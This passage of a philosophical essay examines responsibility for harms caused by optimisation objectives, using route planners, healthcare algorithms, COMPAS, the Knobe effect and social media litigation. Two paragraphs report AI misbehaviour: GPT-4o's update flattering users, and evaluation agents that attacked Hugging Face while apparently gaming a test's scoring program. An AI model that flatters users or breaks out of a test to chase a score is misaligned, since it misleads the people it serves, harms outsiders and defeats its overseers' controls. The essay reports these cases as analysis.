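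The researchers then simulated a correction. According to NIHCM, an American health care research foundation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* makes clear that these figures describe the make-up of the selected group, not a Black patient's chance of selection.

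The researchers took the results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and manufacturer then developed a version that predicted a combination of cost and illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. PBS puts the reduction at 84%. The researchers also offered other organisations free help correcting their software. A later evidence review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health and Healthcare*, found 58 relevant studies, 44 of which examined ways to reduce disparities.

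The bias could have arisen without anyone involved holding an opinion about race. The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so they assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and the developer used cost to estimate sickness. Chicago Booth quotes the researchers as saying that this kind of bias "can arise from reasonable choices".

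If everyone agreed that the programme was for the sickest patients, a defender of the developer could fairly call this a measurement error rather than a moral judgement, because whether cost tracks sickness is a question of fact. But an insurer might run the same programme mainly to save money. Cost would then not be a faulty proxy, and choosing it would put savings ahead of the sickest patients. The code would be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the developer made a factual mistake or a choice about whom to help. Counting chronic conditions instead raises its own questions, since a mild condition gets the same weight as a severe one.

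### How sure is sure enough?

In 1953 the philosopher of science Richard Rudner claimed that scientists make value judgements in their scientific work, not only when they decide what to study. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, quotes his main argument. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense", so accepting a hypothesis involves an ethical judgement.

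Johnson adapts an earlier example about belt buckles. One engineer checks buckles for car seat belts, and another checks buckles for trouser belts. Either could pass a defective batch, but the first should plainly demand more evidence before passing a batch. The threshold formula gives the same result. If passing a bad batch of seat-belt buckles is 99 times worse than scrapping a good one, she should be more than 99% sure that a batch is sound. If passing a bad batch of trouser-belt buckles is only 3 times worse, her colleague needs to be only more than 75% sure.

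Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in such cases inductive risk, because induction means drawing conclusions that go beyond the evidence. One way to avoid the ethical judgement is to report only how probable hypotheses are, without accepting them. People usually credit this proposal to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, although Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that Jeffrey thought it faced great difficulties. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 90%, and may be wrong about that. Defenders of the proposal answer that stating one's confidence does not amount to accepting anything.

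For a practitioner, the proposal is partly workable. If her program gives the clinic a probability, the clinic can set its own threshold, and it knows more than she does about what a missed case would mean. But she still has to choose what the program predicts. The hospital in the Obermeyer study set its own cut-offs, which didn't help because the scores predicted the wrong thing. She also can't leave the decision to the user if her program acts on its own results, as when it has to give a driver a route rather than a list of probabilities.

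The philosopher Heather Douglas adds that people rely on what scientists say because scientists are experts. This authority gives scientists a general responsibility to be "neither reckless nor negligent", so they must consider what will happen if others believe them and they are wrong. A toxicologist who calls a chemical "probably safe" knows that factory owners will act on her words and may forget the "probably". Douglas's standard is demanding but not absurd, because it requires the care we expect from anyone whose actions could hurt people and does not hold scientists responsible for every error.

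Johnson thinks this applies more strongly to machine learning, since one program can affect far more people than one scientist. She cites evidence that risk scores influence judges, often widening the gap between sentences for marginalised groups and for others. Douglas also describes the ethics boards that review research on human subjects as a way of sharing responsibility. Institutions set up these boards after individual scientists made bad decisions, and Johnson wants something similar for machine learning.

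### Could a perfect engineer avoid values?

Johnson mainly asks whether an algorithm could be free of values even in principle, if its engineer never made mistakes and had no interest in profit. She argues against the value-free ideal, which holds that only epistemic values (such as accuracy and simplicity), not social or ethical ones, should guide a scientist's inferences.

One of her arguments comes from Rudner. A program that detects human shapes with 75% accuracy could be acceptable for switching on office lights, but in a self-driving car it would kill people. The engineer therefore can't decide how accurate the program must be by looking only at its accuracy.

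Her main example is COMPAS, the risk-scoring program from the Loomis case. In 2016 ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of its scores and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate it did White defendants. Later work found that a given score meant about the same thing for both groups. Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows.

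Suppose that 60% of people labelled high risk are later rearrested, and 20% of those labelled low risk, whatever group they belong to:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| High risk but not rearrested | 30 | 10 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were labelled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
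| Share of those rearrested who were labelled low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The labels are equally reliable for both groups, yet a person in group 1 who would have stayed out of trouble is more than four times as likely to get the wrong one. Mathematicians have proved that a program's scores cannot mean the same thing for both groups while its two error rates are also equal across them, unless the groups have the same rate of rearrest or the predictions are perfect, so the perfect engineer would have to choose which to equalise. Johnson observes that both sides in the dispute appeal to the consequences of error. Critics of COMPAS emphasise what a false label does to Black defendants, who already fare worse in the justice system, and its defenders fear that judges without a score would be even more biased.

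Johnson also argues, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can separate epistemic values from social ones. Her example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research on driving showed that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson thinks the earlier researchers preferred a simple theory with one kind of metabolism, and that this preference carried with it a social habit of treating men as the standard case.

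The example is less decisive than the one about COMPAS. The researchers' assumption was false, so a scientist who cared only about accuracy would also have had reason to reject it. Social habits may well explain why nobody checked it, but better science would have led to the right dose.

### Where the argument moves too fast

Sterkenburg makes a more general criticism of this kind in a draft paper from December 2025. He agrees with Johnson that values enter machine learning, but thinks she reaches this conclusion too quickly in some of her arguments. She notes that any finite set of data is compatible with many conclusions, so a learning program needs further assumptions to choose between them, and argues that values influence which assumptions engineers adopt. Sterkenburg replies that beliefs about the subject matter can also guide the choice of assumptions.

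In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a program to read handwritten digits, using postcodes from letters that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They designed its neural network on the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in the others, which limits what the network can learn. They adopted this assumption because they thought it was true of images, and people with opposite politics could agree on it.

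Sterkenburg also finds epistemic reasons for general methods of learning. One common method is to pick, from a set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Mathematicians have shown that if the set is simple enough, there is enough data, and new cases come from the same source as the training data, this model will probably be almost as accurate on new cases as the best candidate. An engineer can justify using the method by citing this result, which doesn't depend on her moral opinions.

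Not every choice in the digit reader had a reason of this sort. LeCun's team measured the system's mistakes by the average squared error, partly because the training method needs a measure that changes smoothly, and a count of wrong answers does not change smoothly. That reason is practical, neither a belief about handwriting nor an ethical value. Sterkenburg thinks real projects always involve such choices, and that a careful account of them is more useful than the claim that everything in machine learning is value-laden.

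Sterkenburg's criticism applies to some of the route planner's design. A practitioner who searches for rounds with a genetic algorithm because it finds shorter ones than the alternatives needs no moral defence for preferring it. But the criticism does not cover her choice of distance as the objective. Sterkenburg deliberately treats deciding what counts as an error as part of stating the problem, which comes before the learning he analyses, though he admits that the two are hard to separate in practice. He also does not dispute the argument from inductive risk, which he says most people regard as the strongest one. Johnson's conclusion is therefore most secure when applied to the choice of objective, even if her argument for it sometimes skips steps.

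### What a zero does not mean

The practitioner may still object that giving something zero weight doesn't mean judging it unimportant. She left the drivers' hours out of the objective because the firm had no records of them, and she would strongly reject the idea that drivers don't matter. Similarly, someone can buy the cheapest shirt in a shop without concluding that the people who sewed it are worthless.

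The practitioner is right about her beliefs. The formula determines how the planner ranks routes, and we can't infer her character from it. A nine-hour limit, for example, doesn't prove that she thinks a day of nine hours and one minute is intolerable. Researchers encourage people to confuse a system's objective with its designer's beliefs when they call the objective the system's "values", as LaCroix (2022) does in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*.

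But her critics do not need to know what she believes. Sterkenburg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward between motivating reasons, which are a person's actual reasons for doing something, and justifying reasons, which count in favour of doing it. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes for better health care for the elderly. He does it for profit, but the vote may still be justified because elderly people need the care. The practitioner's motive for leaving hours out was innocent, but there may still be no good reason to let the planner take four hours of a driver's day to save 100 metres.

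The critics' claim is worth making only because the weight on hours needs a moral justification. The claim would be trivial if it meant only that the weight affects people, because, as Ward says, it is almost a tautology that choices with practical consequences affect things people value. The colour of the planner's buttons also affects people, but it normally needs no moral justification.

Giving a factor a weight of zero is sometimes justified. If the route-planning software could not affect the length of the drivers' day, leaving hours out of its formula would do no harm. The only available measure might also be worse than none, for instance if the developer could estimate tiredness only by filming the drivers' faces all day. Or someone else may already protect the drivers. Suppose a dispatcher rejects every route longer than nine hours, and the software then offers the next shortest.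 The software and the dispatcher together produce the same result as a nine-hour limit, even though the formula has no term for hours, but this protection disappears if he approves every route he is shown.

If making a moral judgement means considering whether an objective's results are acceptable, then somebody can therefore choose an objective without making one. The practitioner may never have considered the results. If somebody had asked her whether a driver should work four extra hours to save the firm 100 metres, she would have said no immediately. Her answer would show that the formula misrepresents her opinion, but also that she knew enough to write a better formula.

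## Whether not having considered the harm is an excuse

When a driver complains about his fourteen-hour day, the practitioner can truthfully say that she hadn't considered the possibility. How far this excuses her depends on why she hadn't considered it.

### Five states of mind

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal law, separates people who cause harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. American courts also recognise wilful ignorance, which they usually call wilful blindness. A practitioner who writes an objective that counts only kilometres could be in any of these states of mind:

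| State of mind | What she thinks about the drivers' hours |
|---|---|
| Intention | She wants the days to be longer, perhaps so that some drivers will resign |
| Foresight | She is practically certain that the days will be longer, but doesn't want this |
| Recklessness | She sees a serious risk of longer days and goes ahead without a good reason |
| Negligence | The risk doesn't occur to her, though it would have occurred to a careful practitioner |
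| Wilful ignorance | She suspects that the days will be too long and avoids looking at sample rounds so that she won't find out |

A practitioner who says the harm never crossed her mind denies intention, foresight and recklessness, but not negligence, because being negligent means missing a risk she should have noticed. A wilfully ignorant practitioner could not honestly say this, because she did suspect the harm. The claim is a complete excuse only if a careful practitioner would also have missed the risk.

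Wilful ignorance and negligence can look the same from outside, since in both cases she never opened the sample rounds. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In that case, a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents. It didn't tell him about the copying, and he found no problem. The Court treated the company as if it had known about the rival's patent.

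By this test, a practitioner is not wilfully ignorant if she leaves hours out because the courier firm has never recorded them, but she would be if she had advised the firm to stop recording them in case the figures looked bad.

### Double effect

A practitioner who did foresee the longer days might say that they were only a side effect. The doctrine of double effect sets out when this is a good defence. Catholic theologians developed it from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, and Joseph Mangan (1949), in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, gives four conditions under which a person may do something that she knows will have a bad effect:

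1. The action itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. She intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not her means of producing the good one.
4. She has a sufficiently serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people living nearby. The other bombs the same number of people in their homes to frighten the enemy into surrender. The doctrine may permit the first raid but not the second, because the second pilot needs the deaths to achieve his aim.

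The route planner easily meets the first two conditions and probably meets the third. The test for the third is whether the practitioner would still have got what she wanted if the bad effect had not occurred. Route C, which saves 100 metres but adds four hours, would be just as short if the roads were empty and the driver got home early, so his long day is not a means to the short route.

The planner fails the fourth condition because 100 metres is nowhere near a good enough reason to take four hours from somebody. The same long day might be justified if the van were carrying blood to hospitals during a flood and route C were the only road open.

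The fourth condition is harder to meet for optimisation than for a single decision. The pilot weighs one factory against the people living around it. A practitioner who gives hours zero weight authorises the planner to make any trade it can find between hours and distance, including trades she would reject at once. She could claim a proportionate reason only if she had one for the worst of these trades. Limiting hours, or giving them even a small weight, reduces what she has to justify.

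The American political philosopher Michael Walzer thought the traditional conditions were too lenient on soldiers. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he adds that soldiers must not only have no wish to kill civilians but also try to kill fewer of them, and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. A practitioner who sets an objective with no term for hours makes no such attempt to protect the drivers, although protecting them would add only a few hundred metres of driving and put nobody's life at risk.

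Some systems do not clearly meet the third condition. Suppose a developer builds a video feed to maximise the minutes each user spends watching, and a thirteen-year-old girl watches until two in the morning. The system scores higher because she is watching during hours when she would otherwise be asleep. A defender could reply that the developer wanted the minutes and not the tiredness, and philosophers disagree about how closely a harm must be tied to a person's means to count as a means itself. But this reply is much weaker here than for the route planner, because a driver's tiredness does not help the route planner meet its objective.

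Double effect is a defence for people who considered the harm and decided that the good was worth it, so it doesn't help a practitioner who never thought about the harm. The fourth condition requires a reason for permitting the bad effect, and nobody can permit something she hasn't thought of. Her objective may still turn out to be justified, as the vote of Ward's nursing home owner may be, but only by luck.

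### The chairman who only wanted profit

Most people do not accept "I was only after the profit" as an excuse from someone who knew about the harm. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories, chosen at random. In the first, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

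Of the people who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. His attitude was the same in both stories. He pursued one quantity and gave the environment no weight.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story, in case the result was peculiar to companies and pollution. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends a squad there, which moves the soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, and 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in both experiments rated the blame deserved by the man in their story at 4.8 on average, and the praise at 1.4.

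These are small samples from one city, but later studies have found the same result. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early research, lists replications with other side effects, in other cultures and with children. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which retested 28 well-known psychology findings in many countries, also reproduced the result.

Researchers disagree about what the result means. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people call the harm intentional largely to say that the chairman deserves blame, because "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. Knobe replied that they were not disputing his finding about ordinary language. He had already suggested that blame explains the choice of word, and had found a correlation of 0.53 between how much praise or blame people gave and whether they called the side effect intentional. But he calculated the correlation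 across the harmful and helpful stories together. The harmful stories raised both blame and the number of people who answered "intentionally", so the two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

A survey also cannot settle whether the chairman deserves the blame. Knobe himself says that ordinary usage is not the final authority, and that side effects might be unintentional even if people call them intentional. The experiment does suggest that people would blame a practitioner who, when a colleague warned her about the drivers, replied that she only cares about kilometres. It also suggests that they would give her little credit if her shorter routes happened to reduce air pollution.

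Unlike our practitioner, the chairman heard about the harm from his vice-president before he decided, so the story is about someone who foresaw the harm and didn't care. To test the excuse that nobody considered the harm, researchers would need a version in which the vice-president mentions only the profit and the chairman never asks about anything else.

### Blame for not knowing

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) gives the example of a doctor who treats a premature baby with too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know that the dose was dangerous, but he would have known if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read the journal a benighting act, because it left him ignorant, and the treatment an unwitting wrongful act. On this approach, he is to blame for the injury because of the earlier failure. It matters that he knew what sort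 of thing he was risking, since everyone knows that doctors who stop reading may harm their patients.

Tracing raises a problem about luck. Suppose another doctor left the same journal unread but had no premature babies to treat that month. He was equally careless, and it seems odd to blame him less because of which patients came to his hospital. Smith asks whether the first doctor is to blame for the injury as well, or only for not reading the journal. Likewise, two practitioners might both skip the sample rounds when only one of them works for a firm in a city with slow streets.

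Gideon Rosen thinks tracing leads much further back than people expect. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), he argues that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance, which requires that it resulted from some earlier blameworthy act. Suppose the practitioner didn't open the sample rounds because she thought it was enough to check that the program found short ones. On Rosen's view, she is to blame for that belief only if it resulted from something she had neglected before, such as a training course on testing. But she may have skipped the course because she sincerely believed it was a waste of time, and then we have to ask where that belief came from.

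According to Rosen, the search can end in blame only at a moment when she did something she knew was wrong. He allows that such moments may happen, but claims they are so hard to identify, even in our own past, that we should rarely be confident that anyone deserves blame. His argument also covers ignorance about morality. In an earlier paper he discusses a Hittite slave owner who, like everyone he knew, thought slavery was acceptable. If the slave owner took as much care over his opinions as anyone could expect of him, Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him for holding slaves.

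Elizabeth Harman replies in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) that false moral beliefs do not excuse people in this way. Someone who does wrong because he thinks it is permissible usually fails to care enough about the people he is wronging, and we can blame him for that even if he formed his opinions carefully. Harman accepts that ignorance of ordinary facts can excuse, so her argument does not by itself show that the practitioner is to blame if she doesn't know that her planner produces fourteen-hour days. But if she knows this and sincerely believes that drivers have no claim to anything better, Harman would not excuse her, though Rosen might.

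Harman's idea could still apply to some practitioners who never considered the harm, because people tend to notice what they care about. If a practitioner remembered to allow time for charging the vans but forgot to allow time for the drivers to eat, we might suspect that she cared more about the vans. But this is risky evidence, because people also forget things they care about a great deal.

George Sher, another American philosopher, gives an example. On a very hot day, a mother leaves the family dog in her van while she collects her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but this time a dispute delays her for hours, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She loves the dog, and she did not knowingly do anything wrong at any earlier point. Many people still think she is to blame. Sher concludes that a person can be responsible for failing to notice something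 she should have noticed, given what she knew and what she is like.

If Sher is right, Rosen's requirement is too strict. But we don't have to settle Sher's case to judge most practitioners, because the practitioner was doing her job, while the mother was dealing with an emergency. Software projects usually include a check of what the system does before a client relies on it. If the practitioner skipped that check to meet a deadline, we can trace the harm to that earlier failure, and a message or project record may even show that she knew it was a failure. Rosen is right that such a record would not prove she thought it wrong to skip the check, but it would make her claim of innocent ignorance harder to believe.

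### How much looking is enough?

Nobody can look for every possible harm, so careful practitioners also need a point at which to stop. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed a rule. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss:

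B < P × L

Suppose checking fifty sample rounds would cost the developer $300 of the practitioner's time. If there is a 5% chance that the planner creates dangerous working days that cause $100,000 worth of injuries, the expected loss is $5,000, so she should do the check. If a hundred courier firms use the same planner, the loss could be a hundred times greater, while the check costs about the same. Someone who builds a widely used system therefore has less excuse for not checking than someone who builds a tool for one office. Many people dislike that Hand's rule puts a price on injuries, but even for a single firm, the answer would change only if these injuries were valued at less than $6,000.

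The rule seems to require her to estimate the probability of a harm she hasn't thought of. Courts avoid this difficulty by asking about kinds of harm. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court explained California's approach in *Social Media Cases* (2023), an early ruling in the litigation over addictive apps. To decide whether someone had a duty of care, a court asks whether the general sort of careless conduct involved is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred, not whether that person could have foreseen the particular injury to the particular victim. Kuhl cited a decision about employers who worked with asbestos. They may not have known which employee's family would fall ill, but they should have known from official safety standards that workers could carry the fibres home.

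Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically one describes the kind of harm. "Something might go wrong" covers every harm, while "this driver might fall asleep on this bridge" is so specific that almost no one could foresee it. A sensible description is specific enough that a careful person would know what to check. "Planners that minimise distance can lengthen the working day" meets this standard, because anyone who knows it will check the drivers' hours.

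OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is a real case of this sort. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, because the chatbot had started to flatter people and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The updated model also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions, which is dangerous when people consult it about their health or marriages.

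OpenAI could not have known what the chatbot would say to any particular person, but flattery was a well-documented failure. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had shown that people who compare answers tend to prefer ones that match their own views, and sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI had already published rules that its models should not flatter users. Its staff had discussed the risk, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery.

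Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI went with the users' approval, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The training had just rewarded users' approval, among other things, so good results on that measure were weak evidence that the model had not learned to flatter. OpenAI was not wilfully ignorant, since it had invited the testers' opinions and their complaint was vague. But nobody there could say that the harm was unimaginable. It seems fairest to say that OpenAI missed a risk it had good reason to test for. It deserves some credit for publishing an account that shows this so clearly.

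In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. According to its technical report, published that August, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

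An attack on an outside company by a large group of agents was new, and if that is the right description of the harm, OpenAI can fairly say it was hard to foresee. But researchers had known for years that systems trained to score well sometimes pursue the score in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's own *o1 System Card* (2024) reported a small instance, in which a model taking a hacking test got the answer through a fault in the test's set-up. Anyone who knew this had a reason to make sure that agents with hacking skills could not get out of the test, and to watch them in case they did.

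OpenAI believed that the agents were isolated, so it had considered the danger. Its precaution failed, but whether it was negligent depends on how carefully it had checked the isolation. Because of this incident, a developer who runs such a test after August 2026 can no longer use the excuse that an attack on outsiders was hard to imagine.

### Engagement on trial

Social media companies have at times aimed to increase the time people spend on their apps, a narrow objective that courts have recently had to judge and that affects far more people than any route planner. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in a deposition for a New Mexico case that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said that the company had focused on other measures since about 2017. *Zuckerberg faces families in court over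 Meta's social media harm accusations* (Axios, 2026) reports that a lawyer at a trial in Los Angeles showed jurors a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12% the following year.

In the Los Angeles lawsuits, young people and parents accused Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat of designing their apps to keep children using them for as long as possible. They alleged that this led to addiction, depression, eating disorders and self-harm. They also alleged that the companies knew or should have known about the danger, and could have reduced it with measures such as default limits on session length.

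In her 2023 ruling, Kuhl rejected strict product liability, partly because the apps adapt to each user, unlike a lawnmower that works the same way for everyone. She also thought it unsuitable because the plaintiffs alleged that the harm came from features the companies had deliberately built, not from malfunctions. She let the case proceed as a negligence case, so that a jury would examine the companies' conduct.

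The companies argued that any harm came from other people's posts and videos. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl refused to end the first case on that ground. The plaintiff, identified as K.G.M., had testified that she was harmed by infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends. Kuhl held that a company could be liable for a feature that drew a girl into compulsive viewing, even though she was viewing other people's content. Kuhl left the jury to decide how far the features had caused K.G.M.'s problems.

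K.G.M. was 20 when the trial began in February 2026. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, had already settled with her, so only Meta and YouTube remained as defendants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026), her lawyers argued that the companies had hooked her with infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters. Meta answered that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app, and Google, which owns YouTube, said that YouTube is not a social media site.

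The jury found against both companies on 25 March. It found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that Meta "knew or should reasonably have known" of the danger to minors (Los Angeles County Superior Court, *Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026).

Jurors could reach the last of these findings if they thought either that Meta knew of the danger or only that it should have known. They also found that Meta failed to warn adequately when a reasonable platform designer or operator would have. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contains the same answers for YouTube.

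According to the Daily Journal, the jurors split 10–2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. They added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, for a total of $6 million.

A company that had never thought about minors could have lost on every question about negligence, because the jurors had only to compare its conduct with a reasonable designer's. But they also found clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud" by both companies, according to the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*. In California, malice includes despicable conduct by someone who consciously disregards other people's safety, even without wishing to hurt anyone. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic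 K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s side, quotes Kuhl as saying that the evidence showed Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for young users. On this view of the facts, Meta acted more like the chairman than like a practitioner who never considered the harm.

An article from AEI, an American think tank, criticises the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff's lawyers got around both Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech by treating the apps as defective goods. Kuhl had refused to treat them as goods, but the concern about speech doesn't depend on that label, because a feed is a way of choosing what to show people, as newspapers do. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Kuhl answered that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content she found there.

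Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and so did YouTube (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Most of the cases due to follow have ended without a verdict. The second Los Angeles trial ended in a settlement in early November 2026, and in August Meta agreed to pay nearly every American state and territory up to $18 billion in total and to change how its apps work for teenagers (CNA, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). These settlements don't establish that anyone was negligent, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

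The appeal could still undo the one verdict against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. If the higher court decides that Section 230 or the right to free speech protects the companies, they will not have to pay K.G.M., but the court will not have decided that they took reasonable care.

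## Whether the moral judgement can be handed to someone else

A practitioner who notices that her route planner can produce fourteen-hour days might tell the courier firm's transport manager, leave him to decide whether they are acceptable, and then say that the judgement was his. Whether this relieves her of responsibility depends on what she told him and on what he could do about it.

### A quieter beast

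Churchman (1967), in the *Management Science* editorial *Wicked Problems*, borrowed the term "wicked problem" from Horst Rittel. A wicked problem is a social problem that nobody has formulated clearly, where the information is confusing and the many clients and decision-makers have conflicting values. A proposed solution often turns out worse than the original problem. Deciding how a city's parcels should reach its residents is probably a wicked problem, but finding the shortest delivery route is not.

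Churchman said that operational researchers deal with wicked problems by solving one piece and leaving the rest to somebody else, usually a manager. He thought this tamed only the problem's growl, so that it no longer showed its teeth before it bit. He proposed that it is morally wrong to tame part of a wicked problem but not the whole. He knew this would sound ridiculous to colleagues whose teachers had told them to attempt only what was feasible.

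Taken literally, the principle would condemn most useful work, including a planner that shortens badly designed rounds and gets everybody home earlier. Churchman is mainly concerned with deception. Specialists usually defend themselves by saying that they told the manager they had not solved the whole problem. Churchman suspects that this defence is weak, because a large computer program built on months of expensive data collection gives the impression that most of the problem has been solved, whatever its maker says. He adds that con men know they can deceive people while being completely frank with them.

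He offers no evidence that managers react like this, and it may be condescending to assume that an experienced transport manager cannot understand a plain warning. But it is easy to imagine the manager reading in the handbook that the planner ignores working hours, then seeing a detailed map with a saving of 11.3% beside it and assuming that software this precise would not produce an absurd working day. The warnings that Wisconsin requires on reports with COMPAS scores may have the same weakness.

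Churchman ends by asking what it means to inform the manager. It could mean that specialists protect themselves legally, or that they try to reach a deep mutual understanding of which parts of the problem remain untamed. The practitioner could check which she has done by asking the manager what he expects to go wrong. If he doesn't mention long days, she has not informed him yet, and showing him the ten longest rounds would probably inform him better than rewriting the handbook.

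### When another person's decision breaks the chain

If the manager does understand and sends out the rounds anyway, the practitioner can appeal to an old legal idea that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined in *Causation in the Law* (1959). The book asks how we pick out the responsible cause of a harm from everything that contributed to it. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, a waiter lays a knife on a table and somebody stabs a person with it. The stabbing would not have happened without the waiter, but nobody would say that he caused it.

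Hart and Honoré's general rule is that a later voluntary act breaks the chain of responsibility. If I start a fire in a forest, I am still responsible when an ordinary breeze spreads it. If the fire spreads only because a stranger pours petrol on it, the stranger is responsible for the spread. The rule applies only if his act is fully voluntary, meaning that he knows what he is doing, has a fair choice, and is not acting under duress or in a predicament that I created.

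Honoré later defended the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). Without a limit like this, he argues, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to her parents, her teachers and the doctor who kept her healthy. People would lose the sense that some achievements and failures are especially their own.

The rule has two exceptions. A person can remain responsible if she gave someone else a commonly exploited opportunity to do harm, for example by leaving a car unlocked in an area with many thefts. She can also remain responsible if she gave the other person a reason to act, by bribing, advising or persuading him.

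This rule helps the practitioner less than she might hope. *Causation in the Law* describes the person who breaks the chain as someone "who intends to exploit the situation created by the first", as quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law. The transport manager normally has no such intention. He wants short rounds, as she does, and sends drivers out on the rounds her software recommends. The rule would fit better if he wanted to get rid of his older drivers and used the planner to exhaust them. In the ordinary case, the exception for giving reasons also counts against her, because labelling a round "optimal" amounts to advising him to use it.

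The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Hart and Honoré were asking the wrong question. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he held that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain, even if it is voluntary. If the practitioner knows that managers approve nearly everything the planner suggests, this manager's approval does little to break the chain between her and the result.

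The two approaches give different answers in a British case, *Kennedy (No 2)*. A man supplied heroin to an addict, who injected it and died. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, treated the injection as the addict's own free and informed decision, so the supplier had not caused the death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* calls it strange to use an addict craving his next fix as a model of free choice. A developer relies on a similar idea of freedom if it says that a girl who watched its video feed until two in the morning could have put down her phone. On the article's Feinbergian account, people who consciously exploit someone's weakness cannot excuse themselves by saying how easily that person gave in.

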